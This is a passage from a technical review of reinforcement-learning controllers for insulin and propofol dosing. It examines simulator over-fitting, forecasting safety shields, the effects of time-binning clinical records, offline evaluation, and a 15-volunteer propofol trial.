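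Another option is a filter that checks each dose against a forecast. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that such a filter restored safety when policies met unfamiliar virtual patients. But the filter's forecasts come from a model learned from data. If that data came from a simulator in which glucose always falls after meals, the model would predict the same fall, and the filter would approve the decision to wait.

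Beolet and colleagues accept that safety rules help, but add that enough of them may reduce performance. For example, a designer could allow the learned policy to act only when the patient is far from both meals and low blood glucose, which would make the policy much safer but leave it little to improve.

### Whether better scores mean better health

A policy that scores as well in real patients as in simulation will help them only if the score is related to their health. There is good evidence of this relationship for glucose. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (1993), 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes received either conventional or intensive insulin treatment. Among those with no eye disease at the start, intensive treatment lowered average glucose and cut the risk of developing eye disease by 76 per cent. It also made severe hypoglycaemia about three times as common.

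The trial did not use time in range, which requires frequent readings. In *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials*, Beck, Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) later estimated it from the participants' finger-prick tests. The risk that eye disease would progress was 64 per cent higher for every 10 percentage points less time in range.

If that association were causal and held at every level, Fox and colleagues' gain of one percentage point over PID would lower the risk by about 5 per cent, and a gain of 15 points would roughly halve it. Both figures assume that the whole simulated gain carries over to people. They also cover only the damage from high glucose, so they would leave out the harm if a policy achieved the same gain while causing more lows, as policy B did in the worked example.

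Pushing glucose closer to normal does not help everyone. In the 2009 NICE-SUGAR trial, doctors treated about 6,100 intensive-care patients to a target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL, which most people would consider closer to ideal, or 180 mg/dL and below. Within 90 days, 27.5 per cent of the patients with the stricter target had died, compared with 24.9 per cent of the others. These patients were critically ill and most did not have type 1 diabetes, so the result does not apply directly to people with type 1 diabetes.

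The clearest benefit of BIS is in preventing awareness during surgery. In *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia*, Myles, Leslie and colleagues (2004) randomised 2,463 patients at high risk of awareness. Two patients were aware during the operation when anaesthetists used BIS to guide the dose, compared with 11 when they did not. In *Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness in a High-Risk Surgical Population*, Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011) compared BIS with an alarm on the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the breath. They found no advantage for BIS, with seven patients aware in the BIS group and two in the alarm group. Propofol is given into a vein and has no equivalent routine breath measurement, so BIS may be more useful with propofol than this trial suggests.

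Neither trial tested whether it helps to hold BIS closer to a target. *Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery* (Short, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing this. It assigned 6,644 older patients, all under inhaled anaesthetics, to a BIS target of 50 or 35. After a year, 6.5 per cent of the lighter group and 7.2 per cent of the deeper group had died, a difference that chance could explain. The learned propofol policy of 2020 reduced the typical error from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent of the target. At a BIS of 50, that is an improvement of less than one point, whereas the 2019 trial found no clear effect on survival with targets 15 points apart.

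## Tests that change the virtual patient or the timing

Researchers can check for some kinds of over-reliance on a simulator without involving real patients by training a policy under one set of simulated conditions, testing it under another and comparing the scores. A large drop suggests over-fitting, meaning that the policy has learned details of its training conditions that do not hold elsewhere. This inference is reliable only if the new conditions are no harder in themselves, because any controller scores worse on a patient whose glucose is difficult to control.

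Few insulin studies could have detected over-fitting to a particular patient. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* cites a systematic review that covered 23 methods tested on virtual patients. Ten of the methods were tested on a single virtual patient, and only three on more than 30. Fox and colleagues used 30 but mostly tested each policy on the patient it had trained on.

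### One training patient, nine new ones

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. They train a policy to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost, here based mainly on dangerous glucose levels, below a fixed limit on average. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight whenever the cost is above the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates how each small change to the policy would affect the reward and the cost, then makes the change that should increase the reward most while keeping the cost within the limit.

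Kwon and colleagues used a different task from the usual one, with a fixed basal rate and a policy that can recommend a bolus, some carbohydrate or both every five minutes. The policy also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The team modelled type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults, giving nine groups of ten virtual patients. In each group they trained the policy on the first patient for 5 million steps, or about 48 simulated years, and tested it on the other nine.

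| Algorithm | In range, training patients (%) | In range, new patients (%) | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
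| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The targets were time in range above 80 per cent and a Kovatchev risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met these targets on the training patients, but none did on the new ones. PCPO performed poorly on both groups. Its scores hardly changed because it had never learned to control the training patients, so the small gap does not indicate robustness.

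After the drop, the seven other algorithms still beat the consensus target of 70 per cent time in range, but many of the failures were low-glucose events. In the new patients with type 1 diabetes, low-glucose events under CPO were more than 30 times as common as high-glucose ones.

Episode length does not explain the gap, because the scores on the training patients also come from seven-day runs. The policies were trained on single days, so the longer episodes may have lowered both sets of scores.

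Patient difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. The training adolescent was adolescent#001, on whom Zhao and colleagues had their best result, 99.1 per cent in range. If the first patient in each group happens to be easy to treat, part of the gap comes from that rather than from over-fitting. One could check this by training a policy on each of the other nine patients and testing it on that same patient. In a roughly similar comparison by Fox and colleagues, policies borrowed from another patient had a median Magni risk of 10.31 before any adaptation, compared with 6.50 for policies trained on the patients themselves. That supports a real gap, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in the 2026 test is due to it.

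The size of the gap is also uncertain. Kwon and colleagues give separate results for each type of diabetes, and for CPO these average 80.0 per cent in range on new patients, not 76.7. Its gap would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 11.

Some loss was almost unavoidable, because the policies could not distinguish between patients. Their 14 inputs included the current glucose, its trend, the insulin still active and the food still in the stomach, but not how far earlier doses had lowered glucose, and the networks had no memory. A policy given a longer history, such as the four hours that Fox and colleagues supplied, could in principle detect that a new patient is unusually sensitive to insulin and give a smaller dose. The test may therefore overstate how badly such a policy would transfer.

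### Forecasting the result of each dose

The remedy that Kwon and colleagues tested leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a "shield", a program that checks its doses during use. What the shield does depends on the current glucose:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and calls for about 15 grams of carbohydrate.
2. From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it makes no forecast and leaves the decision to the policy, because small errors in this zone led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.
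3. At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the boluses the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate, and forecasts two hours of glucose for each pair. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above a threshold set somewhat under 180.

The forecasts are a weighted sum of several basic glucose curves produced by a neural network. For a new patient, the program chooses the weights that best fit that patient's recent data, so the shield can adapt to the patient even though the policy can't. This adaptation reduced the average forecast error by only 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the group.

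The penalty makes a risky dose less likely but does not forbid it. The weakest setting divides the odds of a flagged dose by about 150. If the alternatives are safe, a dose that the policy gave a probability of 60 per cent drops to 1 per cent, but one at 99 per cent drops only to 40 per cent. Stronger settings reduce this sharply, but the shield always starts from the policy's original probabilities.

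The shield permits a dose only if forecast glucose stays at or above 80 mg/dL for two hours, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during those two hours, then actual glucose after a permitted dose stays at or above 70 mg/dL with the same probability.

The proof is sound, but its guarantee depends on the assumption about forecast errors. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the forecaster's typical error, which they give as 4.4 mg/dL. Their breakdown by group gives much larger average errors, of 12.8 mg/dL in adults with type 1 diabetes and 30.0 in children. If the errors in each group follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 40 per cent of forecasts for children and 27 per cent for adults are more than 10 mg/dL too high. The margin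 therefore provides very little assurance for children.

Even with a small α, patients could be harmed. A week contains 84 two-hour periods, so if α were 1 per cent and the periods were independent, the guarantee would allow at least one low in 57 per cent of weeks.

In the simulator, the shield usually helped. Kwon and colleagues compared it with a simpler set of fixed rules modelled on commercial pumps. These rules block insulin when glucose is low or falling towards a low level, force carbohydrate intake when it is below 70 mg/dL, and force a correction dose of insulin when it is above 250 mg/dL, unless enough insulin is already active. The table gives results for the patients with type 1 diabetes. The event rates and time in range do not add up to 100, so the event rates are not simple shares of time.

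| Policy and safeguard | In range (%) | Risk index | Low events (%) | High events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| CPO, forecasting shield | 86.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasting shield | 85.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

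The forecasting shield does better on time in range and on the risk index, but under CPO the fixed rules left a third as many lows. Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules only replace one danger with another, because they cause rebound highs. Someone who fears a severe low at night more than high glucose in the afternoon could still reasonably prefer the fixed rules.

The largest gains came in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 percentage points under PPO-Lag and 13.5 under CPO. In type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, which matches the average for the six algorithms that improved. The average over all eight is 4.5, because CUP and PCPO became very slightly worse. A shield that picks from a policy's proposals can't do much when the proposals are bad, and for PCPO the fixed rules sometimes did better.

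In virtual patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, three algorithms increased time in range but also made glucose more variable. Under PPO-Lag, for example, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4.4 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose abruptly. Low-glucose events fell under all three algorithms, which fits their explanation, but high-glucose events rose.

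The shield still added between 2 and 5 percentage points of time in range when the simulated patients refused half of the recommendations. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues report each algorithm's results at the penalty strength that scored best. The forecasts also raise the computing time for CPO from 11 seconds to 346, although this may matter little with five minutes between decisions.

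It is less clear that the shield repaired over-fitting in particular. Kwon and colleagues measured its benefit on new patients, but a good forecaster might improve control of the training patient just as much. The forecaster may also have had an advantage over the policies, because it may have already trained on data from some of those new patients. Kwon and colleagues describe its training and test data as different days of simulated treatment, which does not rule this out.

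### Forcing irregular treatment into regular steps

Controllers can also over-fit to the timing of decisions. Doctors and nurses change a dose within minutes in an emergency and leave it unchanged for hours when the patient is stable, but most offline algorithms are designed for decisions at fixed intervals. Researchers therefore often divide a patient's record into equal periods and average the measurements and doses within each, a practice called binning or temporal resampling. Frost and colleagues found it in 43 of the 50 medical studies they reviewed.

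Binning can reverse the order of cause and effect in the data. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 220 mg/dL at 10:20 and raises the insulin at 10:34. With two-hour bins, both events fall between 10:00 and 12:00. The recommended method pairs each dose with measurements from the previous bin, so that the algorithm doesn't use information that came after a decision. Here the previous bin is 8:00 to 10:00, when glucose was normal. The processed record then shows normal glucose, followed by more insulin, followed by high glucose. An algorithm trained on many such records could learn that insulin raises glucose.

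Frost and colleagues counted these reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff responded to high glucose by raising the dose, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff responded to low glucose by lowering or stopping it. Even one-hour bins reversed more than 70 per cent of the pairs. This roughly matches a simple calculation, in which two events 14 minutes apart have a 77 per cent chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94 per cent chance of falling in the same four-hour bin. Averaging also hid many highs and lows, because a dangerous reading and a few normal ones can have a normal mean.

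Records alone can't show whether a policy trained on them would do harm, so Frost and colleagues ran a trial in simglucose. They altered it so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours, with the chosen infusion rate continuing in between. A moderately good policy played the part of the clinician and produced 10 million steps of treatment data. Frost and colleagues then trained three offline algorithms on four versions of these data:

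- the original, with its irregular decisions;
- an interpolated version, which treats every ten-minute step as a separate decision;
- a version with two-hour bins;
- a version with four-hour bins.

One algorithm imitates the recorded doses. The other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, are designed to improve on those doses while avoiding any that the data do not cover. Frost and colleagues trained each combination 50 times and tested the policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

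The two Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original data. Scores fell with interpolation, fell further with two-hour bins and were lowest with four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the clinician it had learned from, and the worst scored 60 per cent below policies trained on the original data. Only one algorithm outperformed the clinician when trained on resampled data, and only modestly.

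Interpolation does not reverse anything, so its result has a different cause. A policy trained on interpolated data learns to set doses that can be adjusted again in ten minutes. If it sets 0.1 units a minute to deliver a one-unit correction and the next decision comes two hours later, the patient receives 12 units. But the interpolated policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small mistakes accumulate, because interpolation turns one decision in the original data into as many as 12.

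Retrospective evaluation, the usual safety check, failed to detect the damage from binning. It uses recorded data to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn. For policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's performance, but in the simulator those policies only equalled the clinician or did worse. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the original and interpolated data. When evaluation uses the same binned records as training, cause and effect are reversed in both, so the policy's mistakes score well. Of the 50 studies in the review, 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

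The trial's score is a weaker measure of safety than it may seem. Frost and colleagues say the reward is derived from Magni risk, but the printed formula uses Kovatchev's constants and multiplies rewards inside the target range by ten. By the measure used earlier for policies A and B, one minute at 50 mg/dL is then penalised only as much as 1.1 minutes at 200. The score is therefore close to time in range, apart from a penalty of 10,000 for leaving the survivable range. Frost and colleagues also examined time in range and early terminations separately, and only the original data led to consistent improvement in both.

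They propose keeping the real timings and building them into the training. The reward for a decision that lasts several steps is the discounted sum of the rewards during those steps, and the algorithm discounts later value by the time that has passed. With a factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, the value of the patient's state after a two-hour dose is multiplied by 0.99¹², or about 0.89. In the binned data, each bin counted as one step, so the value of the state after four hours was still multiplied by 0.99. Training on binned data therefore also gave more weight to later rewards, which may explain a little of the difference.

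The trial drew the intervals at random, regardless of the patient's condition, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues also note that their simulator has few inputs, so it may lose more through binning than a full hospital record would.

### Training on many virtual patients

The most direct remedy for over-fitting to one patient is to train on many, which engineers call domain randomisation. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on robot simulation, reports a controlled comparison of two policies for balancing a pole on a simulated drone. One was trained with fixed physical properties, and the other with properties such as the drone's mass varying by up to 10 per cent. The policy with varied training scored lower during training (398 against 428) but higher when both were tested on 1,000 randomly varied drones (643 against 440).

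The same trade-off applies to insulin. Suppose two patients both have a glucose of 200 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 20 in the resistant patient and by 60 in the sensitive one. Magni risk is lowest near 139, so the best dose is about 3 units for the resistant patient and 1 unit for the sensitive one. A policy trained only on the resistant patient would give the sensitive one 3 units, lowering glucose to 20, which could be fatal. A policy trained equally on both that cannot tell them apart does best by giving about 1.2 units. That dose is safe for both but leaves the resistant patient at 176.

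A policy with memory can avoid most of this compromise by giving a modest first dose and estimating the patient's sensitivity from the result. The range of training patients still has to be right. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that too narrow a range leaves a policy unprepared, while too wide a range makes it perform worse everywhere. Its method widens the range automatically as long as the policy succeeds more than half the time. For drug dosing, a designer would presumably want a much stricter condition.

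Among insulin controllers, the best evidence comes from *Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Milton and Lieck, 2024). Milton and Lieck trained one policy for all patients, without meal announcements, and tested it on virtual patients not used in training. Time in range was 80.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a PID controller tuned to each patient. They also cite 72.7 per cent for Fox and colleagues' controller, but that figure comes from the 2020 trial, which used different meals. PID without announced meals scored only 71.7 per cent in that trial, so the newer test was probably easier. The lead over PID is a fairer measure, and it was 3 percentage points in the newer test and 1 in the 2020 trial.

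A lead of 3 points is still notable because the PID controller had been adjusted to the test patients and the learned policy had not. The result shows that a learned policy can transfer between virtual patients, but not how much the variety in training contributed. Measuring that would require training a second policy on one patient and testing it on the same group. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type-1 Diabetes with Cross-Patient Generalization*, Atanasious, Becchetti and colleagues (2024) also report successful transfer, in their case to virtual adults from different clusters. For propofol, Schamberg and colleagues varied the patients from the start, but drew the training and test patients from the same ranges.

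In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a glucose model trained on pooled data fits the average patient but suits unusual ones badly. They start each new patient with a model trained on someone who responds similarly to insulin, and report that this speeds up learning. To find the match, they set each virtual patient's glucose to 100 mg/dL with no food or active insulin, give a tiny dose and time the rise to 120 mg/dL. Clinicians can't reset a real patient this way, so they would need a rougher test.

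A system can also rely less on a learned policy and more on another controller when a patient is unfamiliar. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines a model-predictive controller with several learned policies that share part of one network. The final dose is an average of the learned policies' dose and the predictive controller's, weighted by the certainty of each. If the learned policies give 0.3 units and the predictive controller gives 0.1, the final dose is 0.2 units when both are equally certain. If the variance among the learned policies is nine times the predictive controller's variance, the dose drops to 0.12 units.

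### The errors that all the virtual patients share

Every insulin test in this section draws its patients from one family of models. Kwon and colleagues' simulator adds exercise and a daily rhythm, but its core equations come from the UVA/Padova simulator, and all its patients derive from the 30 in simglucose. Those with type 2 diabetes are the same 30 with altered weight, insulin resistance and insulin production. New parameter values change how fast or how strongly a simulated body responds, but they don't add processes that the equations lack. A policy that works only because such a process is missing can therefore still pass the test on every new patient.

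Training on varied virtual patients may even increase a controller's confidence in such a policy. If high glucose after a meal always comes down unaided, as Beolet and colleagues suspect it does in one simulator, adding more virtual patients only reinforces a policy of waiting. The learned policies in Lv and colleagues' controller would then produce similar outputs, and the weighting would treat that similarity as certainty.

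Kwon and colleagues calculated both their reward and time in range from the same simulated glucose. The close relationship between the two therefore can't confirm that the policies were not exploiting simulator artefacts, although they take it as confirmation.

A harder test would be to train a policy on UVA/Padova patients and try it on a separately developed model, such as Hovorka and colleagues' model of type 1 diabetes. A large drop in performance would mean that the policy relies on something that differs between the two models, and researchers could then look for human data to resolve the difference. A policy could still pass by relying on an error that both models contain.

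## Evidence from patients' records and from trials in people

Only data from people can reveal an error that several simulators share. Plenty of such data already exist, because a commercial artificial pancreas stores every glucose reading and insulin dose. Beolet and colleagues used such records to train an insulin policy without a simulator, so that it could not learn the kind of behaviour they suspected in Louis and colleagues' policy.

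### Training on 6.9 million recorded steps

More than 10,000 people wear Diabeloop's controller. Beolet and colleagues randomly selected 100 of those who had agreed to share their data, and kept only the days on which the controller had run for more than 70 per cent of the time. This left an average of 284 days per person and 6.9 million transitions in total. A transition is one five-minute step, consisting of the patient's state, the dose and the next state.

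An algorithm can learn about alternative doses from records only if the doses vary. Emerson and colleagues had to add random variation to their simulated recordings, but real users vary some doses themselves. They changed 1.4 per cent of the boluses the controller suggested, and they initiated 1.4 per cent of all boluses. Beolet and colleagues think this helps training, though they did not test it by leaving those doses out. These doses could also mislead an algorithm. Someone about to go for a run may cut the suggested dose, and the record then shows a smaller dose followed by a steeper fall in glucose, but not the run. From enough such records, an algorithm could learn that less insulin lowers glucose faster.

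The policy sets an insulin rate from the insulin and carbohydrate still active, the person's usual daily dose, the time of day, and the last hour of readings and doses. Its limit of 10 units an hour rules out little, because 99.7 per cent of the recorded deliveries outside meals were below it. The standard mealtime calculator and the low-glucose cut-off restrict the policy more. The cut-off acts when a straight line through the recent readings predicts low glucose 15 minutes to an hour ahead.

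Beolet and colleagues trained policies with three offline algorithms, then tested them on virtual patients with the calculator and the cut-off switched on.

| Policy, on virtual patients | In range (%) | Below 70 (%) | Below 54 (%) | Above 180 (%) | Coefficient of variation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 69.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 33.6 |
| TD3-BC | 74.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 22.9 | 36.9 |
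| BCQ | 70.4 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 39.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 57.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 42.9 |

TD3-BC increased time in range by 4.5 percentage points, or just over an hour a day, and also reduced hypoglycaemia. The paper's conclusion gives the gain as 7 points, which does not match its detailed results. Glucose became more variable, with a coefficient of variation slightly above the consensus limit of 36 per cent. Conservative Q-learning had the same data and safeguards, yet its virtual patients spent five times the recommended maximum time below 54 mg/dL, which shows that real records do not by themselves make a policy safe.

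The gain of 4.5 points comes from a test on simulated patients, and Beolet and colleagues treat a good simulated score as necessary but not sufficient. They also used the simulator to choose the inputs, the reward and the algorithms' settings, so its faults could have affected the final policy. That effect should be much smaller than if they had trained thousands of weights on the simulator, because they chose among a limited number of candidates. The test could equally have understated the policy's performance, because the policy learned from real patients and was then tested on simulated ones.

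On the simulated day shown in the plot, the policy gave more insulin than the existing controller when glucose was high, especially about an hour after a meal, and cut back sooner once glucose was falling. When meals were not announced, the policy's lead in time in the target glucose range grew to 8 percentage points, but the existing controller normally receives meal announcements and is easier to beat without them.

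### Estimating time in range without a simulator

Beolet and colleagues also wanted to score policies from records alone. The obstacle is that records show what followed the old controller's doses, and a new policy would have given different ones. Their solution, fitted Q evaluation, trains a neural network to estimate Q, the discounted total score that a patient would collect after a given dose in a given state if the new policy chose every later dose. Training adjusts the network until its estimates obey one rule, as nearly as possible, across all the recorded transitions:

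Q(state, recorded dose) = score now + 0.99 × Q(next state, dose the new policy would give there)

The score can differ from the reward that trained the policy. If each reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL scores 1 and any other scores 0, a patient who is always in range collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. A patient who is in range 70 per cent of the time collects about 70, so Q converts directly into time in range. Scoring 1 only for readings below 70 gives time below range in the same way.

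For example, a user's glucose was 170 mg/dL at noon, the old controller gave 0.1 units, and the next reading was 176. The new policy would give 0.2 units at 176. Training therefore moves the estimate for the noon dose towards 1 plus 0.99 times the estimate for giving 0.2 units at 176. If the old controller rarely gave 0.2 units in that situation, the second estimate is mostly a guess from similar cases. That guess affects the estimate for noon and, through it, the estimates for earlier steps.

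Small errors therefore accumulate. If the guesses are 0.05 too high at each step, on a scale that runs to 100, Q ends up 5 too high. That is 5 percentage points of time in range, more than TD3-BC's lead in the simulator. Such an error can leave two policies in the right order. If their true figures are 68 and 70 per cent and the network overestimates both by 5 points, the better policy still ranks first. Beolet and colleagues cite earlier research that found this pattern and list the inaccuracy among their limitations.

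The ranking of policies is reliable only while the errors in their estimates are similar. The estimate for a policy that strays further from the recorded doses depends on more guesses, and offline training tends to favour doses whose value it has overestimated. In Frost and colleagues' binned records, policies that did no better than the simulated clinician were estimated to do up to three times as well.

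Fitted Q evaluation also gives little weight to long-term effects. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five minutes, half the weight falls within six hours of each recorded moment, when the patient's condition still depends a good deal on what the old controller did. An insulin shortfall that builds up over several days, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, would barely change the estimate.

Beolet and colleagues used the method to test whether adapting a policy to one person improves it. They took 25 further users, with an average of 333 days of records each, and split each user's records into four consecutive parts. They used the first part to adapt the general policy to that person, the second to train the evaluation networks, the third to pick the best version, and the last to make the final estimate. They left out the mealtime calculator and the low-glucose cut-off, so the estimates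 apply to the learned policy alone.

Estimated time in range rose by an average of 1 percentage point, and the lowest figure among the 25 rose from 38 to 50 per cent. The paper also reports that time below range rose by 1 point and time above range did not change. The three shares must add up to 100 per cent, so either "rose" is a mistake for "fell" or the separately trained networks gave inconsistent estimates.

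An average gain of one point is too small to trust. The networks used to evaluate the adapted policies were each trained on one person's data, while those used for the general policy were trained on data from all 25 people. Their errors may well differ, in which case they would not cancel out in the comparison. The rise from 38 to 50 per cent is more interesting, although the lowest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to rise when the estimate is repeated, even if the policy is no better.

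### A propofol policy that follows anaesthetists' doses

Surgical records allow a similar approach for propofol. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, started with records of 6,303 brain operations at West China Hospital. They excluded operations that used inhaled anaesthetics, had large gaps in the record or lasted under half an hour, which left 1,293.

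They used two methods to keep the policy close to what anaesthetists do. The first was to train it with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of doses that the records do not contain. The second was a plausibility check that uses two networks. One predicts the patient's condition a minute after a proposed dose, and the other infers, from the conditions before and after, which dose an anaesthetist probably gave in between. In the simplest version, training penalises the policy when the proposed and inferred doses differ.

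The reward for each minute is 1 point if mean arterial pressure is within 15 per cent of its target, half a point if it is between 15 and 30 per cent away, and −1 if it is further away. Neither the reward nor the policy's 19 inputs include depth of anaesthesia. If heavy bleeding lowered the pressure, a policy that had learned to give less propofol at low pressure would reduce the infusion without any measure of whether the patient was waking up.

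The target is the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation. Nobody knows that average until the operation is over, so a policy in a real theatre would need a substitute. The definition also treats the average the anaesthetist achieved as ideal, so if a patient's pressure was too low throughout, the target is too low as well.

Cai and colleagues added a penalty to discourage unnecessary propofol:

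penalty = (distance from target pressure / target pressure) × dose

The dose penalty was meant to make the policy use less drug when blood pressure is near the target and dose freely when it is far away. As printed, the formula does the reverse: the penalty is zero on target, whatever the dose, and grows as the pressure moves away. At 30 per cent above target, the penalty for the maximum dose is 0.3 points a minute. A patient's pressure may be that high because the anaesthesia is too light for the incision, in which case the penalty discourages propofol when the patient needs it. The effect is probably small compared with the reward of 1 point a minute for being near the target. Still, this looks like an unintentional error, unlike the wrong rewards that Pan and colleagues introduced deliberately.

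Fitted Q evaluation estimated the policy's expected total reward at 73.1, compared with 59.1 for the anaesthetists and 43.3 for soft actor-critic, which has no such restraint. The policy's doses differed from the anaesthetists' by an average of 7.9 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for soft actor-critic. Overall, the policy used about 5 per cent less propofol than the anaesthetists (3.72 against 3.92 milligrams per kilogram per hour).

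The policy's doses differed so little from the anaesthetists' that its 24 per cent higher reward is hard to explain. Steadier adjustment might account for some of the gain, since the policy's doses correlated more strongly with blood pressure than the anaesthetists' did (0.25 against 0.08). Some of the gain may also be overestimation by the network. Comparing doses can't settle this, because the policy made each recommendation for a patient whom the anaesthetist's earlier doses had kept stable, and was never tested on the results of its own doses. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that scores of this kind match clinical outcomes, and call for trials.

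### A simulator-trained policy in 15 volunteers

Moore and colleagues first reported such a trial in 2010. They used their propofol policy, the lookup table trained on one simulated young man, to anaesthetise 15 healthy volunteers in an operating theatre at Stanford University.

The volunteers were 11 men and 4 women aged 18 to 26. An anaesthetist switched on the controller with the first BIS target, 40 or 60, chosen at random. Once the volunteer reached the target, the controller ran for 15 minutes without disturbance. The team then applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to simulate surgery and ran the controller for another 15 minutes before switching to the other target.

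The policy alone chose the infusion rate, with no conventional controller as a backup. The main safeguards were that the volunteers were healthy and had fasted, staff monitored their vital signs to the usual standard, and a clinician could intervene. Moore and colleagues also stopped the policy's learning before using it on volunteers, partly because it is easier to convince an ethics board or a regulator that a controller is safe if its rules never change.

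In earlier pilot sessions with people, BIS sometimes swung back and forth across the target. This was apparently because smoothing the noisy signal added to the drug's delay of about two and a half minutes, so the policy was always reacting to an old reading. The team reduced the smoothing and instead graded each reading by the degree to which it counted as below, near or above target. This steadied control enough for the study to go ahead.

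| Median result | 1,000 simulated patients | Volunteers, both targets | Volunteers, BIS 60 | Volunteers, BIS 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error (% of target) | 3.3 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Time within 5 points of target (%) | 82.4 | 76.1 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| Root-mean-square error (BIS points) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

The volunteers' medians in the table are calculated from the figures that Moore and colleagues give for each person. Their own summary does not agree with those figures. It gives a median of 85.5 per cent of time within 5 points of target, which would mean that the policy did better in people than in simulation. According to the individual figures, the policy did worse in people and missed the 80 per cent goal that the team had set in advance. Only four of the 15 volunteers reached 80 per cent over the whole session.

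At a target of 60, control was about as good as in simulation. Most of the shortfall came at 40, partly because one volunteer had a cold and coughed hard. That person's BIS was near the target for only 28 per cent of the time. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the effects of the policy's last few doses are hard to infer at high propofol concentrations, because BIS responds weakly to extra propofol and more stored drug seeps back into the blood.

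The team also ran the simulator's equations alongside each session, and the predicted BIS often differed markedly from the measured BIS. One volunteer was consistently more sensitive to propofol than the equations predicted, and another was more resistant. The policy never received these predictions, yet it kept both volunteers' BIS fairly near the target. This is the best direct evidence that a policy trained on one virtual patient can work in people whose sensitivity differs from that patient's, by repeatedly correcting the dose from new readings.

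This kind of correction fails when a reading no longer means what it did in training. When eight volunteers were moved from the deeper target to the lighter one, the policy stopped the propofol infusion to let BIS rise, but in five of them BIS stayed low. One volunteer's BIS was still around 40 after ten minutes without propofol, although the equations predicted about 87, close to waking. The clinicians suspected natural sleep, which also lowers BIS. When they spoke to the volunteer and shook a shoulder, BIS rose sharply and the policy restarted the infusion.

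Stopping the drug was the correct response to a BIS below target, and it did no harm in a quiet room. During an operation, it could leave a patient with too little anaesthetic, as could also happen when a muscle relaxant lowers BIS. The simulated patients never slept, so training and testing on them could not have revealed this.

The policy was also slow to put people to sleep, taking about 12.5 minutes. Moore and colleagues write that few surgeons would welcome this delay, and they attribute it to the reward, which discourages overshoot. An anaesthetist gives a large first dose and deals with any overshoot afterwards. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because it also deducts around 50 points for every five seconds that a patient with a target of 40 or 50 is awake. The limit on the infusion rate and the very low discount factor may also have contributed.

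The study had no control group and compared its results only with published figures for other controllers. Its volunteers closely resembled the young, healthy people whose data were used for the simulator's BIS curve, so it provides little evidence about how the controller would perform in a frail patient of 80. It was also far too small to detect uncommon harms. Even a complication that affects one patient in ten has a 21 per cent chance of not occurring in a group of 15.

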